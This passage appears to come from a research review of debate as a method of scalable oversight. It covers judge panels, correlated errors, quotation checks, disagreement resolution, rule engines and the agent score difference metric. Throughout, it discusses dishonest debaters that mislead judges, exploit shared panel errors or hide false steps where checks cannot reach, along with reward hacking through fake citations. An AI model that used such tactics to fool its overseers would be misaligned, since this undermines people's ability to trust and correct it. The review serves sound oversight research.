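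The value of a panel therefore depends on how common misleading arguments are. If judges are 70% accurate on ordinary disputes and 40% accurate on misleading ones, a panel of seven beats a single judge as long as fewer than about 61% of disputes are misleading. An extremely large panel would get nearly every ordinary dispute right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it would beat a single judge only if fewer than about 43% were misleading. Misleading arguments are presumably rarer than that in everyday questions, but in debate training, a debater that found one would have a strong incentive to keep using it.

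The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters err independently and that each is right more than half of the time, rarely both hold. Even voters who never speak to each other and vote by secret ballot share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors tend to coincide. We can recover independence by considering only cases in which the shared influences are the same, such as trials with one particular set of witnesses. But if those witnesses seem honest and are lying, most jurors will be wrong, so the second assumption fails instead. The judges of a debate share even more than ordinary voters, because they all read the same transcript, and one debater wrote half of it to convince them of something false.

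### How shared errors shrink a panel

Error correlation measures how far judges are wrong on the same questions. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every pair of judges has error correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average vote is

Var = p(1 − p) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

With independent judges this is p(1 − p)/K. A correlated panel's average therefore fluctuates as much as that of a smaller independent panel, whose size is

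K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Seven judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.75 independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The effective size is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose seven judges, each 70% accurate, all cast the same vote in half of disputes and vote independently in the other half. Their error correlation is 0.5, and the majority is right about 79% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy.

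A low average correlation can also hide the disputes on which a panel does badly. If one dispute in five is misleading in the way described above, the error correlation over all disputes is only about 0.06, which gives seven judges an effective size of five. But the panel is still right on only 29% of the misleading disputes.

These conditions matter for debate-by-jury, Voudouris's proposed partial remedy for judge hacking. He expects juries to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that combining the verdicts of jurors who share a bias can amplify the error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which he wrote with Witte and Akata, raises four open questions about designing such juries: whether jurors' confidence is reliable, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether people and AI systems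 should sit together. Agreement statistics cannot show whether jurors' errors are correlated, because measuring that requires knowing which verdicts were wrong.

### Correlations that change with the case

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models. The models approved or rejected 1,557 items with known answers, including factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs. Many of the bad solutions and programs contained a planted error. Each model judged every item four times, once without randomness and three times with some, for a total of 174,384 votes.

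Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score that the models partly share. They estimate the correlation between hidden scores separately for good and bad items. This "latent" correlation is generally higher than the correlation between votes, so we can't use it in the formula for effective panel size.

Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer hardly reduced the loss, and the median latent correlation between one model's answers was 1.00. Openly available models from different families had average latent correlations of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than models from different families. Panel members from different developers may therefore still make the same mistakes.

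In their simplest model, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the latent correlation. For judges who are right 80% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 14%. An unlimited number of judges would thus remove less than a third of a single judge's 20% error.

The averages for good and bad items were close, but individual pairs of models could differ considerably between the two. This affects how many approvals a panel should require. Developers who fear false acceptances might demand unanimity. Suppose five judges each accept 80% of sound steps and 25% of flawed ones. If their errors are independent, all five will accept only about one in a thousand flawed steps, but also only 33% of sound ones.

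In an extreme case, the judges remain independent on sound steps but always vote together on flawed ones. They would unanimously accept 33% of sound steps and 25% of flawed ones, so unanimous acceptance is weak evidence that a step is sound. A four-to-one vote would be much better evidence, because flawed steps would never split the panel. Debate training could push judges toward this situation by favoring flawed steps that fool all of them.

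Li and Hai used half of the items to choose a voting threshold and the other half to test it. They measured loss by combining false rejections with false acceptances, and tried several weights for false acceptances. The average loss was 60.25 with simple majority voting, 52.50 with a threshold that took the weights into account but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 with one that also used the measured correlations. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for how much worse a false acceptance was than a false rejection. But nobody in these tests chose items to exploit the panel, and a threshold that works well on ordinary items may work poorly against trained debaters.

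### People judging before and after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They analyzed responses from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules, with ten pairs of opposing statements on each.

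In one debate, the honest debater had to show that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market. It pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The dishonest debater argued that the government had only funded research and given up on it: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. Each person judged one debate or questioned one consultant, without looking anything up. They chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and afterwards. The team also asked beforehand about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it.

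| Condition | Sample | Right before | Right after | p, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

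Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and only four the other way. With consultancy, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence in consultancy still rose from 57 to 73, more than it did in debate.

This supports the earlier evidence that an opponent protects human judges, but the result is modest. With 92 people, an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The people in the debate condition also started ten points below those in consultancy, which left them more room to improve. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who began with a false general belief and from 62% to 70% among those who began with a true one, though neither change was significant on its own.

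The researchers also asked some people a different question after the debate, to test whether the benefit carried over to the rest of the topic. After the debate about the American ban, for example, the new question could be about an accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as in ordinary debate but not significantly above chance. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether the benefit carries over.

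Human verdicts were more often right when the judges were more confident. In the combined data from debate and group discussion, 61.3% of the verdicts after the debate were right. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Discarding less confident verdicts could be worthwhile for training if debates are easy to run, although a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong. Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it than the others, but this difference wasn't significant.

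Judges' confidence may be less useful in other settings. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater that learned to make judges more confident in false claims would also weaken any filter based on confidence.

### Voting and discussion among people

The team formed the 72 groups in the table after the judging, by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met. The majority vote counted every verdict equally, while the weighted vote gave more weight to more confident judges, so one judge with a confidence of 90 could outweigh two opponents at 40 each.

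Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any human condition, but it was right in only two more groups than majority voting (47 versus 45). For both methods, the significant result is that groups did better after the debate than before it, which doesn't test whether a group does better than one judge.

In the three experiments that supplied the votes, single judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Condorcet's formula gives roughly 63% for three independent judges of that accuracy, and the majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. But with only 72 groups, the gain of about four points over a single judge could easily be chance.

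Dividing the groups by belief suggests that voting improves accuracy when most judges begin with a true general belief, but not when most begin with a false one. Judges who began with a true belief were right about 70% of the time after the debate, and groups with a majority of such judges were right 83% of the time. Judges who began with a false belief were right about 44% of the time, and groups with a majority of them were right 42% of the time.

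Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy in either of two experiments. In one, 127 people read a debate and then talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, a gain that was not significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. In the other, each person discussed the case with two language models, one arguing for each statement. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, but this gain was also not significant.

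In both experiments, discussion raised people's average confidence by about five points. Developers who select verdicts by confidence after a discussion might therefore accept more verdicts without getting better ones. Collecting votes before judges talk avoids this problem and costs less.

### Language models judging alone

The effect of debate varied widely from one language model judge to another. The table shows the results when the team gave the models no instructions about what to believe.

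| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041), and did not differ significantly between the two formats. Carro and colleagues think the larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate.

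The smallest models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. A panel of copies of one model that all read the arguments in the same order would share this error. If some copies read them in the reverse order, the error would show up as disagreement between the copies.

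The researchers instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief, to give debate more errors to correct. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy then changed little. Debate moved it slightly further toward the belief it was given, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Consultancy moved it away from that belief, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false, as though it deferred to whichever consultant it met.

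Under these instructions, debate significantly raised the accuracy of two other judges, GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%). The team also tried assigning personal backgrounds to the three smallest models and directly altering their internal activity, but debate did not significantly raise accuracy under any of these methods.

### Votes among language models

Voting should add little if models make many of the same mistakes, and a large test without debaters supports this. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small models judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts.

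Majority voting in the ten possible three-model panels drawn from the five best judges added only 0.06 percentage points to accuracy, which is within the standard error of about 0.12. Three independent judges who were each right 89% of the time would reach almost 97%, so these judges must have made largely the same mistakes.

However, every judge could see the reference answer, so the task was often just to compare two answers. Some of the shared mistakes may have come from how the experimenters extracted or matched answers. A debate judge has no reference answer, which leaves more room for both improvement and error. The 0.06 points are a reason not to expect much from a panel, but they are not an estimate of what a debate panel would gain.

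Laddha and colleagues also let three judges criticize each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every arrangement they tried, whether the panel mixed different models or used copies of one. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025) reports that discussion among models was substantially more accurate than majority voting. Its method decides when to stop the discussion by tracking how stable the panel's judgements are. The conflicting results suggest that the benefit of discussion depends on the judges, the task and the rules for the discussion.

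### Discussion among language models

Carro and colleagues used panels of three or seven model judges. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from three developers, and the judges also received different demographic backgrounds. The researchers gave each judge a true or false general belief. Judges with true beliefs had a majority of one in half the panels, and judges with false beliefs did in the other half.

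| Type of panel | Final accuracy, 3 judges | Final accuracy, 7 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Uniform, confidence-weighted vote | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Uniform, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Uniform, discussion with required agreement | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Diverse, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |

Moving from three to seven judges did not significantly change final accuracy in any format. The largest increase, for confidence-weighted voting, did not come from the debate, because the seven-judge panels were already 63.1% accurate before it. The averages were near 50% largely because of the design. Three-judge majority votes were right 95% of the time when most members had been given a true belief and 12% when most had been given a false one, so the vote mainly reproduced the majority's initial belief.

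Forcing uniform panels to agree hurt accuracy the most. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = .022) and ended significantly below that of uniform panels in the other three-judge formats. But the team counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, so much of the five-point fall may reflect panels that reached no verdict rather than panels that accepted a wrong answer.

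Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). The accuracy of uniform seven-judge panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change, but the difference between the two changes was significant (p < .001). Results for three-judge panels were in the same direction but not significant. The debate had lowered the diverse seven-judge panels' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3% before the discussion, so part of their gain only made up for that loss.

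Judges in the minority tended to give way. In uniform panels of three, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, these figures were 54% and 5%. Both differences were significant (p < .001). A correct minority did not always fare better than an incorrect one:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
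|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Correct minorities in uniform panels tended to give way more often, but the tendency was not significant after correction, even when the researchers took the judges' confidence into account (p = .22). Diversity significantly changed the pattern in seven-judge panels (p < .001) but not in three-judge panels (p = .21).

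The researchers suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive among identical judges, which would challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they also acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may have held on to them more firmly. The researchers told judges to answer from their assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may have been following instructions instead of weighing evidence.

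These models' confidence was a much poorer guide to their accuracy than people's confidence is to theirs. It depended more on whether an answer fitted the assigned belief than on whether the answer was right. Judges assigned a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so a vote weighted by confidence could give the correct answers less weight.

Carro and colleagues call their results on panels preliminary. The judges on their diverse panels differed in both model and demographic background, so the benefit could come from either. They tried only two panel sizes. The questions required unfamiliar facts but little multi-step reasoning, and some of the judges were not much weaker than the debaters. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. They also did not test voting by diverse panels, although the case for juries most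 clearly supports independent votes from judges with different weaknesses.

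## Changing what the judge sees and checks

Besides adding judges, developers can make verdicts more reliable by changing what a single judge reads, which facts the judge can check, and whether the debaters may change their minds. Each of these remedies usually prevents one kind of error but not others.

### Quotations, speaking order and checklists

The simplest remedy stops debaters from inventing evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used software to compare each quotation with the story and tag it as verified only if it matched exactly. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues gave similar instructions and also told the judge to distrust anything in ordinary quotation marks. Model judges did worse when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, which is direct evidence that verified quotations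 help in debate.

But a genuine quotation can still mislead. In the rental example, a debater could accurately quote a code comment that reads "refunds require a deposit", even though the cancellation page does not apply that rule. Automatic citation checks have the same weakness. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that a citation-checking program matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its sources, or determine whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers had a language model with web search review the citations that the program labelled fabricated or unverifiable, and accepted the program's "real" labels without review. That shortcut had worked on earlier data but failed on the new citations.

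Khan and colleagues also had model judges read every debate twice, once in each speaking order. They could swap the order without rerunning the debate because the debaters wrote each round simultaneously. If the debaters had taken turns, swapping their speeches would have put replies before the arguments they answered. With human judges, a different person has to read the second order, because the first judge would remember the debate.

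Having the judge read each debate in both orders shows which verdicts depend on order. Suppose a judge, like Llama-3.1-8B in the previous section, is right 83% of the time when the honest side comes first and 42% when it comes second, and that every debate it gets right in the harder order it also gets right in the easier one. Then both readings are right in 42% of debates, both are wrong in 17%, and the verdict changes in 41%. Keeping only the consistent verdicts raises accuracy from about 62% to 71% but, like dropping low-confidence verdicts, discards many debates.

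Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round. Developers may be able to shorten debates further when judges can read the whole answer, since a single critique without rebuttals worked about as well as a full debate for the more capable of these judges.

Checklists, explicit decision criteria and training in weighing evidence are remedies borrowed from research on how professionals make judgments. Those professionals include court judges, who also make anchoring and statistical errors. Liu and colleagues mention these remedies but did not test them. The closest evidence is discouraging, since lists of points to check did not make Recchia and colleagues' participants more accurate. A criterion can also be wrong for a particular case. For example, an instruction to favor physical evidence might have helped in *The Diamond Necklace* but not in the football story.

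Khan and colleagues trained their human judges and kept 21 of 30, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. This selection didn't use the answer key, but selecting for agreement may favor people who make the same mistakes. Without a comparison group of untrained judges, we can't tell how much the training helped.

### When a few factual checks make verdicts worse

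In one small experiment, letting the judge check some facts led to more wrong verdicts. The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all.

The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or a smaller 8B Llama model. It had not read the description, but before giving its verdict it could ask a separate model whether the text supported particular statements, and that model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

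| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The 20-query test covered only 39 debates, so the true rate could still be several percent. Some of the smaller differences for the 8B judge may also be due to chance.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. One cause, seen in about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, was that the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the answering model denied it. The judge once asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed. The answering model replied "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest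 debater look unreliable.

In about 80% of its cases, the 8B judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accepted that debater's conclusion. A judge in the rental example could make the same mistake by confirming that the refund routine subtracts 50 dollars. Both debaters accept that fact, and it doesn't show whether a deposit came first.

The experimenter attributes the wrong denials mostly to the experiment's design. A better answering model might fix them, but it would not stop a judge from checking the wrong fact. The 70B judge was already right 98% of the time with no queries, perhaps because the correct answers looked more plausible. That left little room for checks to help in these debates. The same number of queries might help more on questions where the judge would otherwise guess.

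### Letting the models change their minds

A judge would be less likely to check irrelevant facts if the two models first worked out which claim their answers depend on. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Two different models answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
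2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the claim or step that accounts for their different answers.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, then writes a new argument.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers used very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. They compared the protocol with a debate in which neither model could change its answer, and with double consultancy, in which the models wrote their arguments without seeing each other's and the judge then read both. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

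| Models | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | More accurate model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and questions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. Its advantage over double consultancy was smaller, and with GPT-4o and Claude, double consultancy did better on average. A judge who always accepted the more accurate model's answer would also have scored slightly higher overall, but developers may not know in advance which model is more accurate.

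The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little influence on the result. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge was right on about 59% of questions, so roughly four in ten of those agreements must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a wrong agreement an "agreement trap". When they tried stronger judges with this pair of models, debate, which had previously done worse, did about three points better.

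Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes partly to good calibration, but their evidence would look the same if the models were always confident. The models' confidence scores had small errors when they chose the right answer and large errors when they chose the wrong one. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 75%, so a model that always reported high confidence would have a squared error of 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6's errors were close to these, at 0.075 when it kept a right answer and 0.549 when it gave one up, so its confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right.

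The protocol assumes that both models cooperate. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because the dishonest model could refuse to change its answer and wait for the other to give in. When GPT-4o had the right answer and Claude had the wrong one, GPT-4o adopted Claude's answer in about 86% of turns, based on the reported frequencies. It gave up wrong answers about equally often, so it seems to have yielded to disagreement regardless of who was right. In an ordinary debate, GPT-4o would have had to keep defending the right answer, and the judge would at least have seen an unresolved dispute.

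Even among honest models, agreement after a discussion is weak evidence. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), six model judges were unanimous on 55.4% of items before a discussion and 95.3% after one round, but accuracy barely changed. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved toward the majority shown to the judges. When the judges reconsidered without seeing each other's verdicts, about 80% of the increase in unanimity still occurred. Developers should therefore record the models' initial answers and treat a question as disputed if those answers differ, even if the models later agree.

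### Letting a program settle the disputed step

Developers can use disagreement to find a doubtful step without relying on the models to settle it. In *CoEvo* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Liu used a rule engine, which applies fixed written rules, to decide which claims were right. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find faults in air-handling equipment, diagnose patients and analyze legal cases.

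The model writes several competing chains of reasoning about the same case. Software identifies a dispute when two chains assign incompatible states to the same thing or different causes to the same observation. For example, one chain might attribute cold air to a stuck valve and another to a faulty sensor. The challenging chain must specify a rule and a query that would distinguish the two explanations. The rule engine then runs the query on the facts of the case. A claim gains reward if the engine upholds it and loses reward if the engine overturns it. If the engine cannot decide, neither side gains anything.

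Disagreement between the chains helped locate errors. Between 42.5% and 46.1% of disputed steps were wrong, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% of similar steps on which the chains agreed. Because this comparison missed some errors that the chains shared, the engine also screened every step for violations of its general rules.

The researchers then tried other ways of settling disputes. On the equipment cases, the trained model reached the right answer through sound reasoning 92.7% of the time with the rule engine, 88.3% with a learned model as checker, and 78.8% with a vote among the chains. Running the more detailed checks on every step gave 92.4% but used 3.4 times the resources. Applying the usual number of checks to randomly chosen steps lowered the score by 7.7 points.

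Building the rule engines took 28 to 62 hours of expert work per field. Zhang and colleagues point out that an engine is only as correct and complete as its rules, which came from the same knowledge as the test cases. To check this, they rescored the clinical cases with a separately built set of medical rules. The overall score changed by only 1.1 points, but the two sets of rules gave the same verdict 91.4% of the time. Passing either set of rules does not prove that a diagnosis would be right for an actual patient.

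The approach fits the rental example well, because running the cancellation page would show whether it can trigger a refund without a deposit. But no program of this kind can decide whether a safety experiment measures what its designers intended. If developers passed such questions to a human judge, a dishonest debater would have a reason to put its false step where the rules don't apply. CoEvo removes that incentive by not rewarding undecided claims, but this leaves those claims unsupervised. A rule engine also can't settle a dispute that nobody can reduce to a particular step. Prover-estimator debate tries to address this problem.

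### When to show human raters AI help

An AI system can help a person check a claim, provided that the person does not simply copy its answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a human check.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested when human raters should receive AI help and what they should see. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable ratings that gave the most common verdict. Human raters working without its help could also search online.

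The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving these 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed the human raters different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but misled raters when it was wrong. In another condition, raters saw two full analyses arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a single round of debate. This prevented overreliance but did not improve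 accuracy, and raters may have ignored both analyses.

When raters saw the search results and quotations, their majority votes on the difficult sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the same division of work reached 90.3% overall with unassisted raters. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them the AI's full analysis with its verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy. The results support leaving the cases where the model is confident to the model, showing inexperienced raters evidence without a verdict on the rest, and testing again as the raters improve.

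This policy depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which may not hold for other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of work in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions on reading, specialist knowledge and deception. Dividing the work raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On a subset of questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of this gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, so people were mainly adopting its right answers rather than catching its mistakes.

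In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that assistance can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Without help, majority decisions were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When people saw three possible answers from the model, that share fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. On a test of detecting deception, when the model's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

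The unassisted group correctly answered some questions that Sonnet got wrong. Choosing whichever was right on each question would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than using the better source alone. The comparison between assisted and unassisted people was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the decline.

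### Testing whether a remedy rewards honesty

High judge accuracy can make a useless protocol look good. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery describe a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate, but the protocol would reward the model just as much for lying.

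They propose measuring the incentive directly with the agent score difference, or ASD:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms, which means the AI scores a little higher when it argues for the true answer.

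A judge with these probabilities leans toward whatever the AI argues. The judge would be right half the time if the AI defended answers at random, and 90% of the time if the AI was honest in 90% of cases, but the ASD would be 0.29 either way. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads both sides in both runs. If the true answer gets 0.8, the false one gets 0.2, and the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.2), or about 1.39. For OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

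Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a squared-error version of the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The maximum score was 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. An AI rewarded for agreeing with the judge's prior belief scored 1.24, so most of debate's score could have come from the judge's own knowledge. A single argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, far above consultancy. The researchers suggest that talking to the judge gives a consultant more opportunity to manipulate. But they also told the consultant that its arguments did not have to be correct, which may have contributed to the difference.

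Developers could test a remedy such as quotation checks by measuring the ASD with and without it on questions with known answers. They should also let the debaters adapt to the remedy, because in current experiments researchers only tell models to argue for true or false answers and assume that the models imitate dishonesty well.

The average ASD can still hide a serious failure. Suppose the ASD is 1.39 on 99 questions, but on the 100th the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.1 and the false answer 0.9. The ASD on that question is −2.20, while the average over all 100 is 1.35. Training would teach the debater to lie on that question and others like it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests also look at the worst scores.
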